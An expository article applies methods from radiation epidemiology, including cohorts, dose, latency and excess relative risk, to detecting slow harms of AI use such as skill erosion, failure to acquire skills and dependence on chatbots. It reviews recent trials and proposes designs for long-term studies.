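# Detecting slow harms from widely used AI systems with the methods of radiation epidemiology

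## Why harms that take years escape ordinary tests

Radiation epidemiology studies how ionising radiation affects the health of large groups of people. Much of its evidence comes from the survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, whose illnesses and deaths researchers have tracked for more than seventy years. *Eight decades of research on the long-term health effects of radiation* (Kamiya, Sakata and Rajaraman, 2025) reports that excess deaths from leukaemia (deaths beyond the number that would have occurred anyway) appeared about 2 years after the bombings. They peaked at 6 to 8 years and then fell rapidly, although some excess has persisted past 50 years. Excess deaths from solid cancers, such as tumours of the stomach, lung or breast, began only after about 10 years.

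Some harms from artificial intelligence may take years to appear. A doctor who reads scans with an AI tool might slowly lose the ability to read them without it, and a student who drafts every essay with a chatbot might never learn to write one. Radiation researchers have spent eight decades developing methods to detect effects that are small, late and easy to confuse with those of other causes, and many of these methods could help here. No published work appears to apply them to AI as a whole, so applying each one is an inference that needs its own argument.

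Stopping the studies of atomic-bomb survivors early would have missed most of the cancers that radiation caused. A researcher who had followed the survivors for one year would have found no excess of leukaemia. One who had stopped after five years would have found the leukaemia but missed the solid cancers. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation (RERF), the Japanese-American institute that runs the survivor studies, estimates in its reference page *Absolute risk (AR)* that radiation caused about 90 to 100 cases of leukaemia and about 850 solid cancers in its main study.

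Leukaemia was noticed before solid cancers among the atomic-bomb survivors, partly because it is rare. RERF's *Leukemia Risks among Atomic-bomb Survivors* recounts that a Hiroshima physician, Takuso Yamawaki, noticed extra cases among his patients in the late 1940s. Solid cancers are common, so a doctor seeing patients one at a time would have had little chance of spotting a modest increase in them. The slow harms of AI are probably more like solid cancers in this respect. People lose skills and form habits they cannot break for many reasons, so any contribution from AI would add to a high background rate. This comparison is an inference, but it is the main reason to use statistical methods rather than rely on alert observers alone.

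### The basic terms

Epidemiologists use *exposure* to mean contact with a suspected cause. The atomic bomb survivors were exposed to radiation, and people are exposed to AI when they use it or live in a setting it shapes. *Dose* is a number for how much exposure one person had over a stated period. Radiation dose is measured in grays, and one gray is one joule of absorbed energy per kilogram of tissue. Researchers later estimated each survivor's dose from their location, shielding and posture at the time of the bombing. AI exposure has no agreed unit, though hours of use per week over a year would be a crude candidate.

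The *outcome* is the event or condition under study, such as death from leukaemia or a failing score on a skills test. A *cohort* is a defined group of people whom researchers follow over time to see who develops the outcome. The main cohort of atomic bomb survivors, the Life Span Study, has 120,321 members, most of whom researchers selected using Japan's 1950 census. *Latency* is the time between an exposure and the appearance of its effect. It is unusually easy to measure in the survivors because each bomb's initial burst of radiation lasted from a few seconds to tens of seconds, so everyone it reached was exposed at almost the same time. Latency is harder to measure in someone who has used chatbots on and off for three years, because that exposure has no single starting point.

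To compare people with and without the exposure, epidemiologists divide one rate by the other. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that over ten years a disease kills 100 of every 100,000 unexposed people and 150 of every 100,000 exposed people. Then:

relative risk = 150 ÷ 100 = 1.5

excess relative risk (ERR) = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5

An ERR of 0.5 means that the rate is 50% higher than it would otherwise be. *Excess relative risk*, an entry in the International Commission on Radiological Protection's online encyclopaedia, ICRPaedia, uses the same definition and adds that researchers often state the figure per unit of dose. Kamiya and colleagues report an ERR of 0.42 per gray for death from solid cancer at age 70 among people who were 30 at the time of the bombing. At a dose of 1 gray, their death rate from solid cancer is 42% higher than it would otherwise have been.

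The excess relative risk (ERR) doesn't give the number of people harmed. If the imaginary disease killed 2 people per 100,000 in one group and 3 in the other, the ERR would still be 0.5, but there would be one extra death instead of the 50 in the first illustration. This is how leukaemia could account for far fewer cases than solid cancers among the survivors even though its relative risk was much higher, at about 5 to 6 compared with roughly 1.5.

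These figures also describe groups. By the year 2000, leukaemia had killed 204 of the 49,204 cohort members whose bone marrow had received at least 0.005 gray. RERF attributes 94 of those deaths to radiation but cannot identify which 94. Its researchers still hope to find a biological signature that distinguishes radiation-induced cancers from others. The same limit very likely applies to AI. If an accountant forgets a procedure, an investigator cannot tell from that one lapse whether software, age or boredom was responsible, and can only check whether such lapses are more frequent among people with more exposure to AI.

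Even then, the comparison can mislead because of *confounding*, a false or distorted association that arises when another factor is linked to both the exposure and the outcome. If teenagers already prone to depression are more likely to turn to chatbots for support, depression will be more common among chatbot users even if chatbots have no effect on mood.

### Which harms

Three kinds of harm recur in the literature on long-term AI use. Two of them concern *unaided performance*, which is how well a person does a task without AI. *Skill erosion* is a lasting fall in unaided performance in a skill the person once had. *Failure to acquire a skill* happens when someone never becomes competent because AI did the work that would have taught them. The third harm, *dependence*, is reliance on AI that a person finds hard to reduce and that impairs their life or functioning. Someone who has tried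 and failed to give up a companion chatbot, and has lost sleep and friends over it, is dependent. Heavy use alone is not dependence, so a programmer who works with an AI assistant all day but could stop tomorrow does not meet the definition.

Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, trace both skill harms to lost practice. People gain and keep skills by practising, so handing the practice to AI can prevent them from gaining a skill or let an existing one decay. The psychologists expect the damage to stay mostly within the skills that people hand over. Basic abilities such as working memory seem hard to improve or damage, since years of research have found that "brain training" improves the trained tasks and little else. The psychologists also stress that the effect depends on how people use AI, since a student who asks for a hint still does most of the thinking.

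Early results fit this account. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, a news report from June 2026, describes a study of experienced endoscopists in Poland. They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before they had an AI detection tool, and in 22.4% of those they performed without the tool in the three months after it arrived. The same report describes a randomised trial at the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task and then took a quiz on what they had learnt. Those who used an AI assistant averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%.

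The first result appeared within months and the second after a single task. They are evidence that using AI can weaken unaided performance or learning in the short run, but they don't show whether the effect grows, levels off or fades over ten years of use. Cash and colleagues say it is far too early to be certain about the long term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly refers to "early" evidence that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage people to trust its output without enough scrutiny.

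### What short tests can miss

Developers do most of their safety testing on single replies or single conversations. A tester sends a prompt, and a person or another model grades the answer. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, argue that this procedure suits risks visible at one moment but is badly suited to risks that build up over repeated use. In their example, a user who shows signs of poor mental health ten times in one conversation might be curious about the subject, but the same signs spread over ten weekly sessions could indicate a more dangerous pattern. The two cases involve about the same amount of text but differ in the time between messages, which a test of single replies leaves out.

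Trials that follow people over repeated sessions are better, but they are short. The controlled studies that Mitchell and colleagues review ran for three, four or twelve weeks. Longer trials are hard to run because participants drop out when they have to keep returning on a schedule, and people who know that researchers are reading their conversations may not talk to a chatbot as they would at home. Random assignment makes these trials good at isolating a cause, but even a perfectly run twelve-week trial can't detect an effect that takes two years to appear.

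Mitchell and colleagues argue for measuring slow harms, but their paper does not prove that large ones exist. Their list of possible long-term effects is broader than the three harms above and includes gradual shifts in a person's beliefs and the reinforcement of delusions.

Ordinary tests can miss these harms partly because they take years to appear, and partly because the tool can hide users' loss of skill while they are using it. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year with 42 staff of a North American hospital system that had introduced an AI tool for planning radiation treatment for cancer. By the hospital's usual measures, planning was 15% faster and the plans were slightly better. But a specialist who used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's version. A senior oncologist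 told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three of the planning specialists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand.

This is weak evidence that skills declined. It rests mainly on what staff said about themselves, there was no comparison group, and the only check on planning without the AI was an informal exercise with a couple of people. The researchers also changed the tool during the year in response to the staff's worries. The study is more convincing evidence that speed and plan quality, measured with the AI switched on, could not have revealed any decline in skills.

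In an older case, accountants relied on an automated system without AI for more than a decade. When their company withdrew it, they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), a study of the case by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, concludes that the effect on skills may not be obvious until the system is gone. Asking people is not a reliable way to detect the loss either. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), another case study of automation at work, found that neither workers nor managers may acknowledge it.

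### AI as an exposure

The obvious alternative to short tests is to follow large numbers of people for years, as epidemiologists do with diet or air pollution. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues propose this in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They compare existing experiments on AI to studying diet by measuring one meal in a laboratory, which helps explain mechanisms but does little to show the effects of eating that way for years.

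Their framework comes from environmental epidemiology, which separates the pollution in a city's air from the amount each resident breathes in. *Personal exposure* to AI is a person's own use of it, such as asking a chatbot for medical advice. *Ambient exposure* is the effect of AI that other people or institutions use. A person who has never opened a chatbot may still have an insurer that judges claims with AI, or wait longer in an emergency department because an algorithm ranked the patients. Researchers therefore can't assume that people who don't use AI are an unexposed comparison group.

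Parikh and colleagues sketch a study of adolescents aged 13 to 17 with no previous diagnosis of depression. Researchers would measure their chatbot use over 12 months, through questionnaires and app logs, and record who developed depression, while accounting for earlier mental health, family circumstances, friendships and social media use. At the time, Parikh and colleagues could find no nationally representative survey that linked AI use to health outcomes, although one survey of 1,163 American adults found that 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose.

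The proposal concerns health, but measuring exposure and dose and following people over time doesn't require the outcome to be a disease, so extending it to lost skills seems reasonable. The proposal studies people who use AI or live with its effects, while *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) applies cohort methods to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Jiang and Colditz followed 200 agents through 18 tasks each to see which habits preceded unsafe behaviour.

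### Four differences from radiation

Parikh and colleagues warn that even comparing AI to pollution can make ordinary AI use look like a sickness. Comparing it to atomic bombs requires even more care, and the comparison fails in at least four ways.

Unlike atomic bomb survivors, who had no say in their dose, people who use AI largely decide how much to use it and for what, within limits that schools and employers set.

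AI can also benefit its users, whereas the bombs' radiation caused cancers and brought no benefit. A chatbot may help a patient understand a diagnosis and still harm the same person in another way. Parikh and colleagues think moderate use could be beneficial and extreme use harmful.

AI products also keep changing. The initial radiation from an atomic bomb ended well within a few minutes, and its properties follow from physics. A developer can replace the model behind a chatbot between measurements, and the chatbot adapts to each user in the meantime.

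Unlike a death from leukaemia, the damage may also be reversible, since a person who has let a skill lapse may be able to relearn it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues looked at how the accountants and their company coped and recovered after losing the system, and Cash and colleagues list refresher training among the open questions. Nobody yet knows how much of a skill comes back after years of relying on AI, or how long that takes.

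## Deciding what counts as harm and testing for it

Whether a lost skill can come back affects what an investigator should count as harm, so it matters from the start of a study. Radiation researchers seldom had to decide what counted as harm, because medicine had already defined most of their outcomes. A pathologist, for example, can identify a stomach tumour without knowing the patient's radiation dose. No medical diagnosis exists for a decline in bookkeeping skill, so an investigator who suspects that AI causes one must define the outcome and build a test for it before counting cases.

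The worry that chatbots are making junior accountants worse at their jobs is too vague to test. An investigator could instead give them a 100-point test of reconciling accounts without AI and make a specific prediction, here with invented figures. Over two years, the scores of those who use AI every day will fall at least 10 points more than the scores of those who rarely use it, and the gap will remain after a month without the tool. This prediction specifies the skill, the comparison, the size of the loss and how long it must last. The investigator should write it down before seeing any results, because if there are twenty tests to choose from, one is likely to show a decline by chance.

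### Why hours of use are not a harm

Hours of use are a rough measure of dose, and they are easy to count because apps log them. A large number of hours can look alarming, but a study that used hours as both the dose and the outcome would only be comparing use with itself, so it could not show whether use causes harm.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that repeated use can also strengthen learning or provide useful support. They argue that an assessment has to specify an adverse outcome and then examine how it relates to AI use. They are cautious because research on social media found that the link between use and momentary well-being among adolescents was positive for some, negative for others and small or absent for the rest. Spending an hour a day with a chatbot could likewise affect two people very differently.

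### Testing a skill without the tool

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates what a person produces with AI, such as an essay or a working program, from what the person can do without it. Fan writes K₀ for unaided capability at the start, or *baseline*, and K₁ for unaided capability after a period of use. The change is:

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

K₁ covers whether the person still has the skill after a delay and can apply it to unfamiliar problems. Good work done with AI is weak evidence about ΔK, because performance and learning can move in opposite directions. Psychologists have found that learning often lasts longer when practice feels harder, such as when people recall an answer from memory or correct their own mistakes.

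Estimating the effect of AI requires comparing the change in users with the change in similar people who don't use it, because people also forget and improve for other reasons. Suppose users fall from 80 to 72 on a test while similar non-users fall from 80 to 78. The users would probably have lost 2 of their 8 points anyway, so the estimated effect of AI is a loss of 6 points.

Researchers should measure the baseline before exposure, but they can no longer do this for the many adults who have used chatbots for years. Someone who scores 72 at enrolment today may already have lost 8 points. The Life Span Study has a similar gap, because the 1950 census came about three years after the excess of leukaemia began. For AI, the best remaining opportunities to measure people before exposure are probably with young people, new tools and workplaces that have not yet adopted AI.

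People who take the same test twice often do better the second time because they remember some of the questions, which could hide a real decline. A new test avoids that, but if it is 5 points harder, everyone will seem to have lost 5 points. Investigators usually deal with this by writing *equivalent forms*, versions of a test with different questions that cover the same material at the same level of difficulty. They try the forms out on people outside the study, then give half the participants form A first and the other half form B first. Any remaining difference in difficulty then cancels out of the average change.

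Even one good test form takes a lot of work. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) went through five versions of a quiz on a programming library. They checked that people who did well on each question also tended to do well overall. They also split the quiz across several pages after screen recordings showed participants scrolling back and forth to work out answers from other questions.

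Participants may also cheat. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway, and around 25% did in a second pilot with stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a different recruitment platform, where they confirmed from screen recordings that participants were following the rules. Unsupervised tests can even show improvement when learning has declined. Fan cites an analysis by Rismanchian and colleagues of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform, which found that after ChatGPT's release, pupils' scores rose on unsupervised work but fell on supervised tests of what they had retained.

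A low score just after someone loses access to AI has at least two explanations. The person may have lost the skill, or may still have it but make less effort because working by hand has become tedious. A retest after a period without AI can help to tell these apart. The scores in this table are invented:

| What happened | Before AI use | First test without AI | After a month without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
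| Brief drop in effort | 80 | 65 | 79 |
| Skill erosion | 80 | 65 | 67 |
| Failure to acquire a skill (learners without AI reach 70) | 20 | 35 | 36 |

The retest is harder to interpret if people practise during the month. An accountant who spends it reconciling accounts by hand may return to 79 by relearning the skill, so the investigator should record how much each person practises. Several retests would also help, because a score that recovers by the next morning suggests a drop in effort, whereas one that climbs over weeks of practice suggests that the person had lost some skill and had to relearn it. Paying people for correct answers would make low effort a less likely explanation.

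There is no agreed rule for how long a loss of skill must last to count as erosion. If an hour of revision restores the skill, most employers would probably not call the lapse a harm. But even a short lapse matters more for a surgeon who may suddenly have to work without the software, so the threshold should depend on the job.

### Skills that people lose, never learn or no longer need

Skill erosion and failure to acquire a skill require different comparisons. Fan distinguishes between using an existing skill and forming a new one, and applies the distinction to a person in a particular field at a particular time, so an experienced programmer is a learner again when starting to use an unfamiliar programming library.

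To detect erosion, an investigator can compare people's current performance with their earlier performance, as researchers did with the Polish endoscopists. That comparison doesn't work for learners, whose scores may rise even if AI slows their progress. In the table, the person who failed to acquire the skill still improved from 20 to 36. The harm shows only when that person is compared with learners at the same stage who practised without AI and reached 70.

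The Next Web's news article *Never-skilling* uses its title to mean failing to acquire a skill. A study that recruited only experienced staff would miss this. A profession could lose a skill without any of its members getting worse at it, if new staff who never learnt it gradually replaced those who retired.

People also drop skills because they no longer need them, and counting every such loss as harm would make almost any useful tool look dangerous. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) presents an economic model of education and AI. One version assumes that AI replaces the middle range of a skill while the two ends keep their value. In that version, workers with basic literacy in the skill can direct and oversee AI tools, and advanced experts can design and supervise complex systems. This raises the question of how people would become experts, since they usually pass through the middle range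 first.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about fractions in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. A calculator can handle fractions, but a child who never masters them will struggle to learn algebra. A skill that nobody uses at work can therefore still matter as a step towards another one.

One workable rule is to count the loss of a skill as harm only if the person, or someone who relies on them, would still need the skill when the AI is unavailable or wrong. Shen and Tamkin applied something close to this. They left questions about writing code out of their quiz, partly because programmers can easily fix syntax errors with a web search or an AI. They kept questions on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which people need to check AI-written code. People who know the job should choose which skills count before anyone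 sees the results, because an investigator who already knows which skills declined could too easily judge those skills important, or obsolete.

### Measuring dependence

Researchers can look for dependence by giving people questionnaires, asking about failed attempts to cut down, or measuring the damage to their lives. These methods will not always identify the same people as dependent.

A *validated scale* is a questionnaire that researchers have tested on large groups to check that it measures what it should. Mitchell and colleagues list several recent scales made for chatbots, covering compulsive use, unhealthy emotional attachment and behavioural dependency. Scales are cheap, and researchers can repeat them every few months. But they rely on people to judge themselves, and Mitchell and colleagues cite work suggesting that users can overestimate how useful a model is and misjudge how much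 they depend on it. Someone may also score high for attachment because they are fond of a chatbot, without being harmed by it.

A failed attempt to cut down is more direct evidence that someone finds their use hard to reduce. However, this measure misses dependent people who have never tried to cut down, and it wrongly counts employees who fail because their managers insist that they use AI. A study could deal with both problems by asking all participants to go a week without using chatbots outside work and recording who manages it.

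Dependence becomes harmful when it impairs functioning, for example when people miss work or neglect friends. But impaired functioning is the least specific of these signs, since depression can cause the same problems.

The World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder is a useful model because it requires both impaired control over gaming and significant impairment in areas such as family life, education or work, normally over at least 12 months. A study of AI could use a scale to find people who might be dependent, then count only those who had both failed to cut down and suffered some impairment. Under a similar 12-month rule, a trial lasting a few weeks could not establish any cases.

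Some researchers hope to replace the questionnaire with a model that estimates a person's score from what they write. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such estimates are only weak approximations unless researchers validate them properly. In a long study, they could also create a false link between use and dependence, because the same chat logs would supply both the dose and the outcome. Heavy users write more, which gives the model more chances to find signs of dependence.

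### What short trials show about skills

Short trials of AI's effect on skill mostly measure learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics pupils. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, the trial ran in about fifty classrooms at a large school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum.

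One group practised with textbooks and notes but no AI. A second used GPT Base, which worked like the ordinary ChatGPT, and a third used GPT Tutor, which had the same underlying model but offered hints instead of solutions. Practice grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than in the group without AI. When the pupils later took an exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the group that had never had AI. The GPT Tutor group showed no statistically detectable loss, although Fan cautions that this suggests, but does not prove, that the tool's design prevents the harm.

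These percentages are relative to the comparison group's grade, so a 17% loss lowers a grade of 60 to about 50. Practice grades were a very poor guide to what pupils had learnt, since the group whose practice grades improved most ended up roughly level with pupils who had no AI. The difference between the two chatbots matters more for a long study, because a measure of dose that added together the hours spent with each would combine a harmful kind of use with one that may be harmless.

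Shen and Tamkin tested adults in the trial at Anthropic, where software engineers averaged 50% on a quiz after using AI and 67% without it. The 52 engineers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request, and the others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took the quiz without AI. The gap in the paper is 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points, though Anthropic reports 17. Either way it is large, at about 0.74 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average). The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

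The gap was widest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin plausibly attribute this to the typical engineer without AI running into three errors during the tasks and having to resolve them, while the typical engineer with AI ran into one. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Seven engineers who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, while four who had it write all their code averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and because the engineers chose their own approach, the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions.

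The engineers took the quiz straight after the tasks, and Anthropic notes that the trial does not show whether the score predicts long-term skill. None of the engineers knew Trio beforehand, so they had no skill in it to lose. The trial is therefore about failing to learn a skill, or at least learning it more slowly over a single hour.

Liu and colleagues ran three online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, each lasting about 13 to 15 minutes. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, and some participants could use a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three additional problems. Participants who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while those who had worked without it solved 74% and skipped 11%. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving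 up, because wrong answers carried no penalty and pay did not depend on the score.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a serious flaw in that first experiment. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, which removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it. Weak participants with AI could meet the practice requirement by copying the chatbot's answers, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions.

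In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues screened people with a test before anyone had access to AI. Exclusions were then almost equal, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%). The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The third experiment, on reading comprehension, was the smallest, with 168 people after exclusions. Those who had used AI answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%, compared with 89% and 1% for the others.

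The second experiment also recorded how people used the chatbot. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% in the group without AI. Self-selection could explain part of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints. The 37 people who had the chatbot but reported ignoring it solved 89%. Since they and the group without AI had both worked unaided, the difference between them must come largely from chance or from the kind of person who turns down help.

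People do not forget how to add fractions in ten minutes, so the decline that Liu and colleagues found is more likely to reflect reduced effort, or the practice that the AI group had just missed. They suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone starts to feel harder. They tested people immediately and say they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. A retest after a break would be most informative in a case like this.

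A few trials have tested people later, and their results conflict. Fan reviews a trial by Barcaui with 120 students, in which those who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes, 211 people studied with or without AI, then took supervised tests without it. Access to AI while studying raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had used AI to explain concepts. Any long study of AI and learning should therefore be able to detect benefits as well as harm.

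### What short trials show about dependence

The trials on dependence are longer, but they have not shown that assigning people to use AI makes them dependent. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial of 981 people by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI. The researchers assigned participants to use text or voice and to hold different kinds of conversation, and collected more than 300,000 messages. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

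In the updated version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on these outcomes. People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. The random assignment does not help to explain this second result, because participants chose how much extra time to spend. Heavy use may have made some of them lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. The lack of a significant effect also does not show that chatbots are harmless, because the trial had no group that went without one.

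Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's behaviour more directly. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it either cold and formal or warm and eager for a relationship, at five levels of intensity. They then assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 had one conversation and returned a month later.

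The appeal of the relationship-seeking versions faded. On a 100-point scale, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions after the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. But people became more attached. Sadness when conversations ended, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, rose over the month in every group, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. It was about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. People who had talked to the warmer versions were also keener to seek AI companionship in future.

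Kirk and colleagues treat this combination of wanting something more while liking it less as an early sign of dependence. They found it in 23% of participants, and estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more would show the pattern. To avoid relying entirely on self-reports, they also let everyone choose whether to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end, which took extra time. About 44% did so, and the odds were about twice as high as in a separate study where people had only one conversation. That comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

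This is good evidence that a chatbot's style can change how attached people feel to it within a month, but it is not evidence of dependence in the stricter sense. The study did not require anyone to try to cut down, and people who had the warm and cold versions did not differ detectably on established scales for depression, anxiety, loneliness and general well-being. Talking about emotional matters for a month left people with slightly worse emotional health than talking about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The pattern of wanting and liking might predict who later becomes dependent, but only a longer study could establish that.

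### From weeks to years

A long study can build on these trials, which provide evidence for a plausible mechanism, lost practice, and suggest which doses to measure. For skills, the dose is probably how often someone asks for finished answers, and for dependence it may be time spent in emotional conversations with a warm chatbot. Researchers can also reuse the trials' tests, including supervised quizzes, counts of skipped problems and the option to say goodbye.

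Fan distinguishes the kind of help researchers assign from the share of the thinking a person does. One pupil can copy a worked hint without thinking, while another checks a finished answer line by line. None of the trials Fan reviews randomised the share of thinking, so they are consistent with the claim that it drives the results but don't prove it. A long study should measure both the help and the thinking, for instance by recording which tool people have and sampling what they do with it.

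None of these trials shows how large the harm would be after years, and multiplying the effect of one session by the number of sessions can't give a reliable estimate. Liu and colleagues' second experiment found a gap of 6 percentage points after about ten minutes of help. Multiplying that gap by 365 daily sessions gives a loss of 2,190 points in a year, which is impossible on a test with a maximum of 100.

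A more modest calculation would have the same fault of assuming that every session does the same amount of permanent damage. The short trials are compatible with two other possibilities. If the drop in effort disappears overnight, a thousand sessions might leave no trace. If small amounts of missed practice add up, the damage after a thousand sessions could be serious even though a test after the first would barely detect it.

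Kirk and colleagues' results show that projections can mislead even over four weeks. Projecting the first day's ratings forward would have overestimated how engaging people would find the warm chatbot. A single conversation had no detectable effect on people's desire for AI companionship a month later, so multiplying its effect would have predicted almost no change, but four weeks of conversations increased that desire. More intense exposure also did not always have a larger effect, since attachment was highest with moderately warm versions and lower with the warmest. Similarly, among survivors of the atomic bombings, excess deaths from leukaemia rose for several years and then fell rapidly, so a straight line through the early figures would have predicted far too many later deaths.

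*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many studies, found no statistically significant difference in the effect of AI between shorter and longer teaching periods. This does not support the idea that effects grow steadily with time, but the studies differed in many other ways that could hide a real trend.

A better step towards a long study would be a trial that assigns people to different kinds of AI help for several months and repeats the same unaided tests throughout. Four or five tests, with the last after a month without AI, could show whether a gap was still growing or had levelled off after the first week, which testing only at the beginning and end would not show.

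## Choosing whom to follow and whom to compare them with

Repeating a test for years is useful only if the right people take it and can be compared with a suitable group. Radiation researchers have met these conditions in two ways. To study survivors of the atomic bombings, they chose a fixed group of people who had been at different distances from the explosions. To study nuclear industry workers, they used dose records that employers already kept.

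### Two model cohorts

The earliest researchers in Hiroshima and Nagasaki ran a series of short, unconnected studies. An outside committee then recommended a single long study with a fixed membership, and the Life Span Study began in 1958. As Kamiya and colleagues describe, the researchers started with survivors who had been within 2,000 metres of the hypocentre, the point on the ground directly below the explosion, and added those who had been 2,000 to 2,499 metres away. They then randomly selected two comparison groups, each the same size as the group of closest survivors and matched to it by city, sex and age. One group had been 2,500 to 9,999 metres away, and the other had been farther away or out of the city. The researchers added 9,530 people in 1968 and 11,409 in 1980, which brought the total to 120,321.

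Choosing people by distance ensured that the cohort included enough survivors with high doses. Even so, 80% of them received less than 0.1 gray, and only 2% received 1 gray or more. Because near and distant survivors were matched by age, a difference in age could not explain a difference in cancer between them. The distant survivors are a particularly good comparison because they lived through the same war and bombing but received little radiation.

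Researchers have lost track of only 0.07% of the cohort. The worst gap is at the beginning, because the study has no data for 1945 to 1950 and the two cities had no cancer registries until 1958.

The International Nuclear Workers' Study, or INWORKS, is larger and needed no volunteers. Its 309,932 members did radiation work in France, Britain or the United States for at least a year while their employers monitored their doses (Daniels, Bertke and colleagues, 2024, *Updated findings on temporal variation in radiation-effects on cancer mortality*). Researchers linked the employers' records to death registries, so they could follow people who had changed jobs or retired. The average follow-up was 34.6 years. The study covers 10.72 million person-years (one person-year is one person followed for one year) and 103,553 deaths, including 28,089 from solid cancers.

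INWORKS starts counting a worker's time at the latest of three dates: the first monitoring, one year after hiring, or the opening of the relevant death registry. Only people who had worked for at least a year could join the cohort, so no member could have died during that year, and counting it would make the death rate look too low. A study of people who have used a chatbot for at least a year would need a similar rule for outcomes such as dropping out of university.

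The two cohorts also suit different questions. The survivors include both sexes and all ages, whereas INWORKS covers only working adults, 87% of them men. Kamiya and colleagues report that people exposed at younger ages are generally more sensitive to radiation-induced solid cancers. A study of workers could not have shown this for children.

### Old records or new volunteers

A *prospective* study enrols people and then follows them to see what happens. A *retrospective* study uses records to reconstruct what has already happened, so it can cover decades without the wait. INWORKS could be retrospective because its outcome, death, appears in official registers.

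Universities keep the marks from supervised exams, but few employers test how well their staff work without software, so the records needed to study lost skills probably don't exist for most skills. A mixed design might be the best compromise. Researchers could find people who sat a supervised exam before they had access to AI, estimate how much they have used it since, and give them an equivalent exam now. This would give researchers a baseline without waiting several years, although people who suspect they have forgotten the material may refuse to resit.

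Researchers also have to decide whether to enrol people who already use AI. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) recruited 1,182 existing users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to AI characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. Existing users are easy to find, and they include people with heavy exposure. But the study missed anyone who had tried the service, found it upsetting and left before recruitment. The Life Span Study similarly leaves out atomic bomb survivors who died before its follow-up began in 1950.

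Late enrolment can also hide harm in the people who remain. Suppose AI lowers unaided scores by 6 points during the first year of use and has no further effect. Researchers who enrolled people in their second year of use would find no decline and might wrongly conclude that AI was harmless. One warning sign would be that long-standing users scored lower than recent ones when they joined the study, but neither group changed much afterwards. That pattern would not prove harm, since weaker performers may have taken up AI earlier.

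Researchers who study drug side effects often avoid this problem by enrolling patients when they first take the drug. An AI study could enrol people when they first get access to a particular tool or first use AI for a particular task. Someone who has used a chatbot for cooking and travel for three years may still be new to using it for writing contracts.

### Students, trainees or experts

Whether to follow students, trainees or experts depends mostly on the harm under study. Experts are suitable for studying how skills erode, but they are scarce, and a narrow specialism may have only a few hundred in a country. Trainees are suitable for studying failure to acquire a skill, particularly if their training ends in a compulsory supervised exam.

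Students are the easiest to recruit and test, but a study that ends at graduation can last only three or four years. A study that followed trainees into their first jobs could cover both harms, because some trainees might never master the skill and others might master it and later lose it.

### When almost everybody uses AI

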